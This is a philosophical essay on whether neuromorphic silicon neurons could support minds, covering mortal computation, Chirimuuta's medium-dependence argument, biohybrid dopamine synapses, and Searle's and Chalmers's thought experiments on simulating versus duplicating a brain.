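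It is also unclear what makes a computation mortal. Kleiner allows two readings of Hinton: a mortal computation could be an ordinary Turing computation whose details an outside programmer doesn't fully know, or it could go beyond some of the limits of Turing machines. Device mismatch fits the first reading. A transistor's threshold error is unknown until someone measures it, and it would be strange if measuring it could affect whether the chip was conscious. Analog circuits give little support to the second reading. Ulmann and colleagues report that analog machines that tolerate small disturbances can compute exactly the functions that Turing machines can. Being analog therefore doesn't by itself let a chip compute functions that a Turing machine can't, though this doesn't refute Kleiner, whose claim concerns computations rather than functions.

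Kleiner's *Consciousness Requires Mortal Computation* gives a different version of the argument, without the step about instructions. It defines a computation as immortal within a class of machines if every machine in the class can run it. If the computation for pain were immortal among computers, every computer would be capable of pain, and Kleiner assumes that some are not. A functionalist can reply that every computer is capable of pain if it has enough memory and runs the right program. That sounds odd, but it doesn't imply that a computer running a spreadsheet feels anything.

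The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues for a similar view from energy use in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Keeping ones and zeros free of errors takes a lot of energy, and brains are very efficient, so Seth infers that any computations they perform are probably mortal. The inference is plausible but incomplete. The analog system whose energy use researchers compared with the brain's did not need to keep its membrane voltages digital, yet it was about 10,000 times less efficient than the brain, so most of the brain's advantage over it must come from something else.

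Even if Kleiner's argument succeeded, it would not rule out consciousness in silicon. In the 2024 paper, Kleiner leaves open whether immortal computations might realise a mortal one, and says that artificial systems with mortal computation could be conscious. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner notes that Hinton proposed mortal computation with industrial uses in mind, and cites BrainScaleS as an example of hardware with continuous dynamics and fine timing. The argument would therefore make a physical emulation a better candidate for consciousness than a numerical simulation of the same neurons.

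### Whether two chips run the same computation

Suppose engineers calibrate two BrainScaleS-2 chips to the same AdEx parameters and give them the same network. Both chips approximately follow the same equations, but their spikes differ slightly in timing. They run the same computation if that means following the equations within a stated tolerance, but not if it means producing exactly the same voltages. Under the stricter definition, a single chip doesn't run the same computation on two successive runs either.

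A more useful standard is that the chips differ from each other no more than each differs from itself between runs. If so, no experiment on their behaviour could tell which chip produced a given trace. The standard is hard to meet. When Kaiser and colleagues drew many samples from their estimated settings, the responses varied considerably more than they did across repeated runs with the original settings, even though all the runs used the same hardware. The most probable settings did better, but so far this method doesn't reliably produce a copy that meets the standard.

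A network that fails that test might still do the same thing. The Braindrop chips compute the same function with different neurons and weights, and a learned skill may survive small differences too. Whether a mind would survive them depends on which features of the activity matter to it, and we can't determine that by measuring the chips.

### Copying a chip by measuring it

Arguably, a chip's uniqueness is only a matter of degree. A transistor's threshold can in principle take any value, but noise hides very small differences. If thresholds vary over a range of 60 mV and noise hides differences below 0.1 mV, there are about 600 distinguishable values, so 10 bits are enough to record each threshold. A finite list of such numbers would describe the fixed pattern of a whole chip as precisely as it could be measured from the chip's behaviour.

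These measurements are hard to make. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) notes that engineers can write an analog weight accurately only if they can read it accurately. They have to estimate it from output voltages, which also depend on leakage and on interference from neighbouring wires. A copy also needs a second chip with enough adjustable settings to compensate for its own mismatch, and some transistor properties can't be adjusted.

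One also has to know what to measure, because a list of a chip's intended connections can leave out physical conditions that its behavior depends on. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure reconfigurable chips. Some configurations worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to overcome this by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures.

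Learning can fill some of these gaps. A commenter on *Hinton*, a post about the mortal-computation proposal, suggested scanning a chip, building an approximate copy and then training the copy on the original's outputs (the gears to ascension, 2023). The scan would supply much of the internal structure, and training would correct errors that affect behaviour. This should give a closer copy than training alone, though nobody appears to have tried it on a large analog network.

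With good enough measurements, a digital computer could also simulate the particular chip, including its flaws, and the learned knowledge would outlast the hardware. So what Hinton called mortal is mostly knowledge that is hard to copy. The simulation would not be a physical emulation, however, and anyone who thinks the currents themselves matter would say that the mind was lost even though the knowledge was kept.

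Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, argues that uploading could not move a mind, because even a conscious copy would have its own consciousness instead of continuing the original person's. Wang takes consciousness to depend on a particular body's structure, history and continuing use of energy, and considers an upload without consciousness pointless.

Even a perfect copy running beside the original would raise the same doubt, since two separate minds could not both be the original. Wang also cannot require that nothing change for a mind to survive, because a brain changes every day. Wang replies that a living brain regulates and repairs itself through those changes, while uploading replaces its parts from outside. On that view, survival depends on how a change comes about, so even an exact measurement of the chip would not be enough to transfer a mind.

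## What silicon neurons leave out of living ones

Even a perfect silicon neuron would lack most of what a living one contains. The circuit imitates a cell's voltages and currents, but a living neuron also releases and senses chemicals, makes proteins from its genes, grows branches and uses up fuel. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that a machine would probably need living material to match a brain. Other philosophers think a neuron's computations can run in any suitable material.

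### The missing biology

Chips differ, but a typical one treats the rest of the cell and its surroundings roughly as follows.

| In living tissue | What it does | In a typical silicon neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitters and receptors | Carry signals across a synapse | A current pulse of a set size |
| Neuromodulators, such as dopamine | Change how synapses respond and learn | Nothing, or a number in a learning rule |
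| Dendrites | Combine inputs according to where and when they arrive | One voltage for the whole cell, though some chips add simple branches |
| Glial cells, the brain's non-firing cells | Clear away potassium and transmitters, and release signals of their own | Nothing |
| Gene expression | Replaces channels and receptors, and helps to make changes last | Nothing |
| Growth | Adds and removes branches and synapses | Fixed circuits, though software can reassign connections |
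| Metabolism | Powers the pumps that maintain ion concentrations | A power supply with fixed voltages |

Leaving out dopamine can change whether a neuron fires. *Dopamine-Mediated Attenuation of OECT-Based Aqueous Artificial Chemical Synapses* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that dopamine weakens both excitatory and inhibitory signals in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Suppose 20 spikes arrive together, each raising a neuron's voltage by 0.6 mV, and the threshold is 10 mV above rest. The total is 12 mV, so the neuron fires. If dopamine weakens each input by 40%, the same spikes add up to only 7.2 mV and the neuron doesn't fire.

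A chip could imitate this by multiplying its weights by 0.6. Dopamine also affects whether changes in a synapse last, which is harder to imitate because it involves learning. The reward term in the Pong experiment served a function that neuroscientists often attribute to dopamine, but the chip's processor calculated it as a number.

Metabolism and glial cells affect firing through potassium. Each spike lets some potassium out of the cell, and the voltage at which the potassium current stops depends on the concentrations on the two sides of the membrane:

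E_K = (kT/q) × ln(potassium outside / potassium inside)

If heavy firing doubles the potassium concentration outside a living neuron, the potassium reversal potential, E_K, rises by 26.7 × ln 2, or about 18.5 mV, where 26.7 mV is kT/q at body temperature. The resting potential rises by less because other ions also contribute to it. The cell is then closer to its threshold, and so are neighbouring cells in the same fluid, even if no synapse connects them. Pumps in the membrane and nearby glial cells remove the excess potassium. In a silicon neuron, a fixed supply voltage represents E_K, so heavy firing doesn't change it.

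### Chirimuuta's argument from cost

Philosophers call a process medium independent if any material with enough suitable states can realise it. *Two senses of medium independence* (Danielle Williams, 2025) takes an example from John Haugeland, who introduced the term. Two people could still play chess if they used radio-controlled helicopters on 64 rooftops. Billiards is not medium independent, because the size and shape of the balls matter.

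In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta (2026) calls a system's functions practically medium independent if they have a formal description that meets two conditions. People must be able to implement it in a fundamentally different material with resources they could reasonably expect to have, and it must account for everything the system is known to do. For a brain, she counts only cognitive functions. Current models of spiking neurons are practical to run, but they miss too much of what brains do. A model of every relevant molecule might miss nothing, but running it for a whole brain would take far too much computing power.

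Her argument that no description will meet both conditions begins with the fact that signalling takes energy, because signalling with a physical object means pushing it away from equilibrium. Brains have to use energy sparingly, because even at about 17 watts the human brain uses around 20% of the body's energy at rest.

Digital codes use their material wastefully. Chirimuuta's example is a person signalling with one forearm. The arm conveys one bit if only "up" and "down" count, but five if an observer can tell 32 angles apart. A digital machine also has to use resources, such as fans for cooling, to stop its other physical properties from interfering. *The case against medium independence* (2024), an earlier version of the argument, calls the unused properties "wasted".

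A code that uses more of an object's properties is harder to transfer to a different object. A lamp that can only be on or off could replace the two-position arm but not the arm with 32 angles. There was no selection pressure for transferability, and evolution reused chemical reactions that cells already had. Most signalling in the brain still consists of local chemistry, which uses little energy. Spikes use more energy and carry messages that have to be fast or travel far. Chirimuuta concludes that brains probably exploit so many properties of living cells that only similar material could do the same work with a feasible amount of resources.

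This is a claim about feasibility. She accepts that a formal description could in principle include every molecule, and she leaves open the possibility that digital AI has an "alien" kind of intelligence. But she considers it infeasible to achieve human-like intelligence, including understanding and consciousness, by approximating the brain's processes on digital hardware.

Whether analog or digital circuits are more efficient depends on how much precision a task needs. To gain one more bit, an analog circuit has to halve the thermal noise on a capacitor, which takes four times the capacitance and four times the energy to charge it to the same voltage. A digital circuit can store one more bit by adding one memory cell. Chirimuuta agrees that digital precision has been worth the resources it takes for most modern computing. Neurons seem to work with much less precision, so this part of her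 argument probably holds for them.

The step about evolution is weaker. Evolution has produced codes with only a few states where noise would otherwise do damage. For example, DNA has four letters and spikes are all-or-nothing. Cells also spend energy correcting errors in copying DNA. Chirimuuta allows that noise limits how fully a brain can exploit its material, but a code that resists noise is also easier to move to another material. Brains could therefore have acquired some medium independence without evolution selecting for it.

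Her argument also lacks a figure for how much more computing power a different material would need. She suggests estimating the power needed to simulate both the chemical and the electrical signalling in one neural circuit. She also cites evidence against her argument, a 2018 study of visual cortex in which an extremely simplified model performed surprisingly well compared with a detailed one. It is unclear whether that would hold for learning, which depends partly on chemical processes that spiking models leave out. Spiking models learn at very different rates from animals, though this may be partly because of their learning rules.

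### The case for medium independence

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and the engineer Neal Anderson hold that neural computation is medium independent. Their main evidence is that the nervous system uses much the same signals for sights, sounds and touch. The rate and timing of the spikes seem to be what matters about these signals, and a silicon circuit can reproduce both. They also point to artificial networks inspired by the visual cortex, which recognise objects and help explain how brains do it.

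They accept that a brain's chemistry affects how it carries out a computation, but they think only the implementation depends on the medium, as it does for every computation. They add that properties which carry no information may still support the ones that do. Their position is less favorable to digital minds than it may sound, because they think that reproducing neural computation, as opposed to simulating it, would take neuromorphic chips, and that consciousness is partly non-computational.

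The philosopher Zoe Drayson bases her defense of medium independence on the definition of computation. Computing means implementing a formal system, such as a set of rules for changing symbols. A formal system has no material of its own, so a computation in neural tissue is as medium independent as one in electronics.

Chirimuuta replies that this assumes the brain implements a formal system. Digital computers do so because engineers designed them to, but the brain evolved without being designed for this. Neuroscientists describe the brain with equations, but they get those equations by leaving out details. Williams distinguishes two kinds of abstraction, formal objects and descriptions that omit details. Corey Maley, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (2023), argues that Piccinini's general account of computation fails on either reading of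 "medium independence". One reading counts too many things as computing, and the other excludes neural computation.

BrainScaleS-2 can implement the AdEx model with capacitors, and a laptop can calculate it, so the model is medium independent. That doesn't make the cortical cell medium independent, because the cell may do things that the equations leave out. Chirimuuta is right about this, but her reply removes only one reason for believing in medium independence. Some simple description may still capture everything cognitively important about the cell.

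The answer could depend on neurotransmitters. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026), a conference abstract, notes that nobody has shown that the brain computes only with spikes. Its author intends to provide evidence that certain transmitters are also part of what the brain computes with. If they are, then either some cognitive operations are not computations, or existing mathematical theories of computation do not describe what brains do, or some computations depend on their medium. Medium-dependent computation would contradict Drayson's definition, but a defender could reply that the chemical part of cognition isn't computation.

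### Using silicon's own physics

Engineers who want better computers may not need to settle this. In *The hardware is the software*, Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023) agree with Chirimuuta that brains work well because they exploit their own material. They conclude that engineers should do the same with silicon instead of making it behave like tissue.

One thought experiment involves sea creatures on another planet that evolved to think with laser light. In the human cortex, communication uses about 35 times as much energy as computation. Light can carry information over long distances with much less energy than neurons use, so the creatures' brains would probably be organised differently. Chips are also made of different material from brains, so copying a solution that suited cells in salt water may not help them.

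Their good example is the silicon retina that Mead and colleagues built. A living retina responds roughly to the logarithm of brightness, and transistors produce a logarithm naturally. In their bad examples, engineers turn biology into idealised equations and then make the hardware follow them, which often takes complicated circuits and reduces efficiency. The leak on BrainScaleS-2 fits this description, since its designers had to flatten a transistor's natural curve.

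That was a sensible trade-off for them, because they wanted to study the AdEx model. Laydevant and colleagues address their advice to people building efficient computers, and they assume that some principles of intelligence work in any material. Chirimuuta also thinks that some of the brain's efficient methods might transfer to other materials, but she doubts that the brain's full range of abilities would transfer with them.

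### Putting some chemistry back

Some devices supply part of the missing chemistry. Ionic devices signal with charged atoms moving through a liquid or gel, as cells do. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* mentions a 2024 ionic device that imitates how dendrites process signals. *Unravelling the operation of organic artificial neurons for neuromorphic bioelectronics* (2024) models artificial neurons that work in liquid, and its equations include the type and concentration of the surrounding ions. *Bioinspiration for bioiontronics* (2026) describes using ions to read and influence activity in living tissue.

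*A biohybrid synapse with neurotransmitter-mediated plasticity*, by Keene, Lubrano and colleagues (2020), describes the best-known attempt to connect such a device to cells. They grew dopamine-releasing rat cells on an electrode made of a soft conducting polymer. The gap between cell and electrode averaged about 100 nanometres. A strip of the same polymer represented the receiving neuron, and the strip's conductance represented the strength of the synapse.

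A 0.3 V pulse on the electrode took electrons from the dopamine the cells had released. This drove ions through the liquid and lowered the strip's conductance. The conductance recovered after the pulse if there was no dopamine, but otherwise part of the drop remained, because the reaction doesn't reverse. A lasting change therefore required both dopamine from the cells and a pulse on the receiving side.

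After the cells had released dopamine for two hours, each of 15 pulses lowered the conductance by about 8.4 microsiemens. Two hours later, the conductance had not recovered, more dopamine had built up, and each new pulse had a 40% larger effect. In another test, the researchers washed the dopamine away and used potassium chloride to make the cells release more. With a weak solution, the cells released too little for the pulses to have any effect, but with one twice as strong, each pulse produced a lasting change of 5.4 microsiemens. Fast-flowing liquid carried the dopamine off and let the conductance recover, which the researchers compare to a living synapse recycling its transmitter.

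This is good evidence that chemicals from living cells can set an artificial synapse's strength, but the device is still far from a real synapse. The pulses lasted two seconds, about two thousand times as long as a spike, and the rat cells were not neurons. The electrode also destroys the dopamine it detects, whereas a receptor binds dopamine and then releases it. Stanford University's *Stanford researchers develop artificial synapse that works with living cells* describes the design as very early-stage, with the main aim of making it work.

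Zhang and colleagues later built an artificial synapse that dopamine weakens, as it weakens synapses in the striatum. Adding 200 micromolar dopamine reduced one inhibitory response to about 60% of its original size, and excitatory responses shrank less. The researchers added the dopamine themselves and used no living cells. In *Dopamine‐Mediated Analog Control of Electrochromic Reactions Through Organic Electrochemical Transistor*, D'Altri, Mariani and colleagues (2026) used a dopamine sensor to control another chemical reaction, so their device has both a chemical input and a chemical output. According to *Organic Electrochemical Transistors for Neuromorphic Bioelectronics*, a 2026 review, some artificial synapses can now distinguish dopamine from similar molecules by how the response changes over time.

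Other groups have linked devices to living neurons electrically. *Organic Transistor‐Based Neuromorphic Electronics and Their Recent Applications* (2026) describes an experiment with two unconnected neurons in slices of rat brain. The experimenters joined them with an organic memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. At first, spikes in one cell caused only small voltage changes in the other. Repeated spikes lowered the memristor's resistance, and once it had dropped by about half, the second cell fired reliably.

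In 2025, engineers at UMass Amherst announced an artificial neuron made with protein nanowires from bacteria. Memristors usually need 0.2 to 2 V to switch, much more than a cell uses. *Bioinspired bio-voltage memristors* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) addressed this problem, and the new neuron builds on that work. Chemicals in the surrounding fluid can change how the neuron fires, and the team connected it to a living cell.

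Chirimuuta wrote that neuromorphic engineering had not yet explored living neural tissue, but others have begun to. In October 2026, McRae reported in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* that small clumps of lab-grown human brain tissue identified Braille characters with up to 83% accuracy when researchers combined several clumps. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, says such systems are attractive because they are energy-efficient and adaptable. *Princeton scientists integrate living neurons into a computer for energy-efficient AI* (2026) describes another project that is also meant to save energy. These motives match Chirimuuta's reasoning, but the results don't yet test it, because recognising Braille doesn't require living tissue.

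### Thinking and staying alive

Chirimuuta quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who calls the line between the brain's information processing and its metabolism "porous". For example, the potassium pumps that keep a neuron alive also affect how easily it fires. But something can affect a neuron's firing without being part of cognition, just as a low battery can slow a laptop without being part of the program.

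A better test is whether the brain uses the variation. Dopamine passes this test because it changes what an animal learns. Routine membrane repair does not, and Chirimuuta excludes it from the functions she has in mind. Potassium, glial cells and gene expression are harder to classify, and the answer may differ between mental abilities.

In *Computation & Consciousness*, Ruffini replies to Godfrey-Smith by proposing that one system computes another when simplified versions of the two change in exactly the same way. By this definition, a chip can leave out a neuron's metabolism and still compute the neuron. But a very crude circuit could match some simplified version of almost any neuron, such as a record of whether the neuron fired in the last hour. The definition doesn't determine which simplifications keep everything that matters to thinking.

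Representing a chemical in a silicon neuron is sometimes easy. In 1991, Douglas and Mahowald represented calcium with the voltage on one leaky capacitor. If cognition depends on only a few more such quantities, designers can add a few more capacitors. Chirimuuta expects it to depend on far more, citing the philosopher Rosa Cao's evidence that every neuron has a suite of chemical sensors. If a chip needed a separate circuit for each sensor in every neuron, these circuits would take up most of its area and leave room for far fewer neurons.

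## Searle's distinction between simulating and duplicating a brain

A mind might depend on the chemistry that silicon neurons leave out. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, compared thinking with photosynthesis and the production of milk. Both depend on particular materials, and nobody expects a computer simulation of either to produce sugar or milk. In Searle's view, a machine with a mind would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers to produce one. Silicon neurons are hard to classify as simulations or duplicates, because they do more than calculate a neuron but reproduce very little of its chemistry.

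### The Chinese room and the water pipes

Searle argued against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English and batches of Chinese writing that he cannot read. Following the rules, he identifies the characters purely by their shapes and hands out other characters in response. Unknown to him, the people outside are giving him stories and questions. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program would do only what he does, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

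Some critics replied that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rule book and the notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised everything and worked in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

In another reply, which Searle credited to people at Berkeley and MIT, the program simulates the firing of neurons at the synapses of a Chinese speaker reading a story and answering questions about it. Its proponents argued that if a machine running this program doesn't understand the story, it is hard to see why the speaker does.

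Searle responded by replacing the computer with an elaborate set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. A man who knows no Chinese operates the pipes. When Chinese characters arrive, he looks up in an English program which valves to turn on and off. After he has turned the right ones, the answer comes out at the far end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and absurd to say that the two together do. He added that the man could memorise the structure of the pipes and do all the neuron firings in his imagination.

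Searle's reason was that the pipes reproduce only the formal structure of the firings, which is the pattern of when each synapse is active. He held that a brain also has causal properties that produce understanding, and he meant the pipes to show that the pattern can occur without them. He called the pattern a "formal shadow" of what the synapses do.

Searle's system of water pipes is a physical emulation, since water flows at each connection and the flow isn't stored as a number. His objection therefore covers more than digital computers. The pipes are an unusual emulation, though, because the man does work that physics does in a brain. He opens each valve by following the program, and the water in one pipe has no effect on the next valve.

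The water pipes in Searle's thought experiment could work without a man to operate the valves. Water drains from a tank through a narrow outlet pipe at a rate proportional to its depth, so its level decays according to the same equation as a leaky membrane's voltage. If the tank's base measures 100 square centimetres and it loses one cubic centimetre per second for each centimetre of depth, its time constant is 100 seconds. A siphon can empty the tank whenever the water reaches a certain height and release the water into other tanks. Tanks connected this way form a leaky integrate-and-fire network that needs no program.

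Searle would almost certainly have said that the tanks understand nothing, since he listed water pipes among the "wrong kind of stuff" for a mind. But his point about imagination doesn't apply to them. A man who imagines the tanks filling is calculating their levels, and no water moves in his head. The man's failure to understand Chinese would be evidence that the tanks don't understand it only if the moving water contributed nothing to understanding, which is the point in dispute.

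The intuition that plumbing can't think remains. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, answers that it seems just as unlikely that a hundred billion neurons could produce experience, yet they do. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, make a similar point with a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. The magnet gives off electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark because the man's arm is too slow by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Someone in the 1860s could have mistaken the dark room for proof that light isn't electromagnetic.

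Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, rejected the comparison. He wrote that electromagnetic waves have physical effects, while the formal symbols of a program have no power except to produce the program's next step. This is a reasonable defence against a claim about programs, but it doesn't apply to the tanks or a silicon neuron, because water and electric current have physical effects.

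### What Searle allowed

Searle accepted that something other than living cells might think. He said a man-made machine could think if it had a nervous system with axons, dendrites and the rest, sufficiently like ours. Whether a different chemistry might also work was, he thought, an empirical question. In the 1990 article, he wrote that it might be possible to make a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes, and called the matter "up for grabs".

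That same year, the biologist John Maynard Smith took Searle to mean that a machine built from transistors instead of neurons could not be conscious. Searle replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he did not hold this view. He argued that any medium would suffice if it could do what brains do, much as aeroplanes fly without feathers but still have to overcome gravity.

Searle also gave little weight to a matching pattern in the letter. He imagined beer cans arranged like the synapses of a brain, with ping-pong balls hitting them in the same pattern as a neurotransmitter acting on a brain under cocaine. However exact the match, he wrote, no neurobiologist would seriously believe that the cans were feeling high. Maynard Smith asked in reply what consciousness could depend on, if not the nature of the units or their arrangement.

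Searle argued that a system must have causal powers equivalent to the brain's to produce a mind, but he did not describe those powers. In his 1990 article, he compared this requirement to the need for an electric engine to match a petrol engine's power output to drive a car as fast. But nobody can measure the power to cause a mind the way engineers measure an engine's power. Philosophers have since proposed formal criteria for duplication, partly to address this problem.

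In 1980, some people at Berkeley raised an objection to Searle that came close to the case of a silicon neuron. They said he was assuming that AI would always mean analog and digital computers, when engineers might one day build devices with whatever causal processes a mind requires. Searle did not dispute this, but he replied that it gave up strong AI, which was a claim about programs.

### Pipes or nervous system?

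A laptop that calculates AdEx neurons is clearly similar to Searle's rule book. The chips that emulate these neurons share some features with his water pipes and others with a nervous system.

| | Pipes worked by a man | BrainScaleS-2 neuron | Living neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes when an input arrives | Flow of water | Current and voltage | Current and voltage |
| What brings on the next spike | A man following a program | The circuit's own voltage | The membrane's own voltage |
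| What takes the spike to other neurons | The man, who turns more valves | A digital message | A surge of voltage along a fibre |
| Chemical signals | None | None | Many |

A silicon neuron fires because of its own voltage, as a living neuron does. In this respect, it is closer to Searle's artificial nervous system than to his water pipes. But its designers built it from a model of firing, so the chip, like the pipes, lacks whatever that model leaves out.

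Whether silicon neurons duplicate a brain or only simulate it depends on which of the brain's causal powers produce a mind. If minds come from electrical activity, a network of silicon neurons has much of what it needs. If they come from chemistry, the network mostly copies the pattern of the brain's activity without the powers that matter. Searle leaned towards chemistry because he thought the mind was as likely as milk production to depend on its specific biochemistry.

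In the 1990 article, however, Searle wrote that certain neurons firing in the hypothalamus cause thirst, and that a molecule called angiotensin II makes them fire. If the firing causes the thirst, an electric current that produced the same firing might cause it too. Searle could reply that the firing has to happen in cells of the right kind, but this example doesn't show that.

Churchland and Churchland argued that an artificial brain needs only the relevant powers of a real one. It doesn't have to smell bad when it rots, just as a flying machine doesn't have to lay eggs. They thought that requiring biochemistry was almost certainly too strong, and cited the artificial retina and cochlea that Mead's group built from analog circuits. They wrote that these devices were "not mere simulations" because they responded in real time to real light and sound, and their output closely resembled that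 of the living organs.

The chips show that some of a retina's work can be done without neurochemicals. But a digital camera connected to a laptop also responds to real light in real time, so this ability isn't unique to analog circuits. The philosophers also acknowledged that the artificial retina doesn't see anything, because it has no brain to send its output to.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had made the same point more forcefully in a 1982 exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that a computer running an oil refinery really controls it rather than simulating control. According to Dennett, Searle had granted that a program on a silicon chip could in principle control a human body exactly as a brain does. Dennett then asked what other causal powers a brain could have, and where their physical effects would show up.

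Searle replied that the effects are conscious states, which are physical features of the brain just as being liquid is a feature of water. He argued that two systems can behave alike and differ inside, as a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed. An engineer can confirm this for locomotives by opening both and finding steam in only one, but nobody yet knows what to look for inside a brain or a chip to tell whether it has conscious states.

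The Chinese room argument doesn't settle the matter either. Searle considered whether a computer might give off consciousness as it gives off heat and a hum. He dismissed the idea as scientifically out of the question, but said his argument was not meant to refute it, because such consciousness would come from the hardware and not the program. Anyone who expects consciousness from a silicon neuron's currents is likewise making a claim about the hardware.

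### Storms and multiplication

Searle wrote that nobody supposes a computer simulation of a rainstorm will leave us drenched, or that a simulated fire will burn down the neighbourhood. He saw no more reason to think that a simulation of understanding would understand anything.

Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects rather than by what it is made of, often answer Searle with the example of arithmetic. A program that simulates multiplying 6 by 7 gets 42, and in doing so it has multiplied them. Likewise, a simulated proof that contains no errors is a proof. Whether this answers Searle depends on whether a mind is more like a multiplication or more like a storm, since simulating a storm does not produce one.

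Searle's examples of fires, storms and stomachs are all defined partly by their physical ingredients or products. A storm, for instance, consists partly of water and wind. These examples show that a simulation can fall short of the real thing, but not that a simulated mind must. Functionalists are just as selective when they choose examples such as multiplication, which is a relation between numbers that any suitable device can work out.

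Searle didn't accept that computers really do arithmetic either. He wrote that when someone types in 2 plus 2 and a computer prints 4, the computer has no idea that 4 means 4. He later argued that whether something computes at all depends on an observer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that on the cautious view of AI, which Searle accepted, even a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation.

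A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers and get 42 without knowing what 42 is, and for most purposes getting the right answer is all anyone means by multiplying. The calculator therefore shows that simulating a process is sometimes the same as carrying it out, but it doesn't settle whether understanding is more than getting answers.

Building a circuit doesn't avoid this problem. An engineer could make an analog circuit whose voltages followed the equations of a storm, but it would produce no rain. A silicon neuron comes closer to duplicating its target only because real neurons have voltages too, so the two share at least one physical ingredient. A laptop will do if a mind is like a multiplication, but if it is like a storm, the circuit needs the right physical ingredients, and voltage may not be enough.

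### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers tries to decide the question with a thought experiment defending the principle that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the way those states depend on earlier states and on inputs. A description of this organisation has to be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave, which for a brain probably means describing every neuron, but it omits what the parts are made of.

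Imagine someone at a basketball game who sees bright red uniforms. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a digital chip. Tiny converters turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach it into numbers, and turn the chip's results back into electrical and chemical signals. The surgeon then replaces a neighbouring neuron, and a digital link takes the place of the converters between the two chips. This continues until the whole brain is silicon. Suppose that the final system has no experience at all. Chalmers argues that this is very unlikely, from four premises:

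1. Each chip does everything its neuron did for the rest of the brain, so the functional organisation never changes.
2. If the final system has no experience, then experience either vanished suddenly at some step or faded over many steps.
3. Replacing a single neuron does not wipe out a whole field of experience.
4. A rational, attentive person whose thinking is unimpaired is not badly wrong about his or her own experience.

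The third premise rules out sudden loss. Without it, the surgeon could switch someone's experience on and off by swapping one neuron back and forth, and no known law of nature has a jump like that. The fourth rules out fading, in which a person halfway through the series would see a washed-out pink but say and judge that the uniforms were bright red. Some people who have gone blind insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired.

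In Chalmers's second argument, experience changes instead of disappearing. Suppose the silicon brain sees blue where the original saw red. Somewhere in the series of replacements, two stages must differ in at most a tenth of the brain but produce noticeably different experiences. The surgeon installs the silicon version of that part beside the living one, with a switch between them. Each flip turns the person's red to blue or back, but the person never notices, because the functional organisation stays the same. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than experience fading.

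Searle discussed neuron replacement in a 1992 book. In one version, which Chalmers quotes, the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers objects that the new thought has nowhere in the brain to occur. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and Searle would hardly say that the silicon was having the thought.

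This is a good answer to that version, but Searle could have offered another version. If experience requires the brain's causal powers, judgement might require them too. The patient's judgements would then fade along with his experience while he went on producing sentences, so he wouldn't be mistaken about the fading. The fourth premise doesn't rule this out, because it rests on the assumption that someone who talks and behaves rationally is still making judgements.

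Chalmers also suggests that someone who underwent the switching experiment would report no change, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute. But the chips preserve behaviour by design, so the person would give the same report whether or not the experience had changed, which means the report isn't evidence either way.

If the argument works, it works for digital chips as well as silicon neurons, so physical emulation would have no advantage over numerical simulation as long as both had the same functional organisation. Chalmers extends the argument to water pipes, and even to a single person who keeps written records of what every neuron is doing.

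### What a replacement part would have to do

The first premise is hard for the chip to satisfy. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* quotes Chirimuuta's objection that a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron would have to be "more like a duplicate". She argues that building one would require engineering well beyond electronics.

No existing silicon neuron is close to being able to replace a biological one. Neurogrid's neurons run at the same speed as biological neurons, but they communicate only by electrical signals. A replacement would also have to release transmitters, let out potassium when it fired, respond to dopamine and form new synapses. The artificial synapse that responded to dopamine from rat cells had only one of these abilities.

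Chalmers allows for some of this. His chips have chemical converters, and he would replace glial cells too if they turned out to matter. Once all the neighbouring cells are chips, a digital message could replace a chemical that used to drift between them. If silicon still couldn't do a neuron's job, he says, the principle would still hold, because it applies only to systems with the same organisation.

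That defence has drawbacks. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with laws of nature that let only neurons, glia and similar materials realise the organisation that consciousness requires, so it could be true without any silicon machine ever being conscious. Also, the more a replacement part has to do, the more it resembles the artificial nervous system that Searle had already agreed could think.

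### Minds as analog computation

Campero and colleagues note that a computational functionalist, who holds that the mind is computation, can still deny that digital machines could be conscious, on the grounds that the computation has to be analog or a hybrid of analog and digital. On this view, a digital computer could imitate the process without carrying it out.

Churchland and Churchland came close to this position when they wrote that brains are computers "in a radically different style". They described neurons as analog because a neuron's firing rate varies continuously with its input. However, they argued against ordinary computers mainly by citing the speed and robustness of parallel networks, and they did not say that a thinking machine had to be analog.

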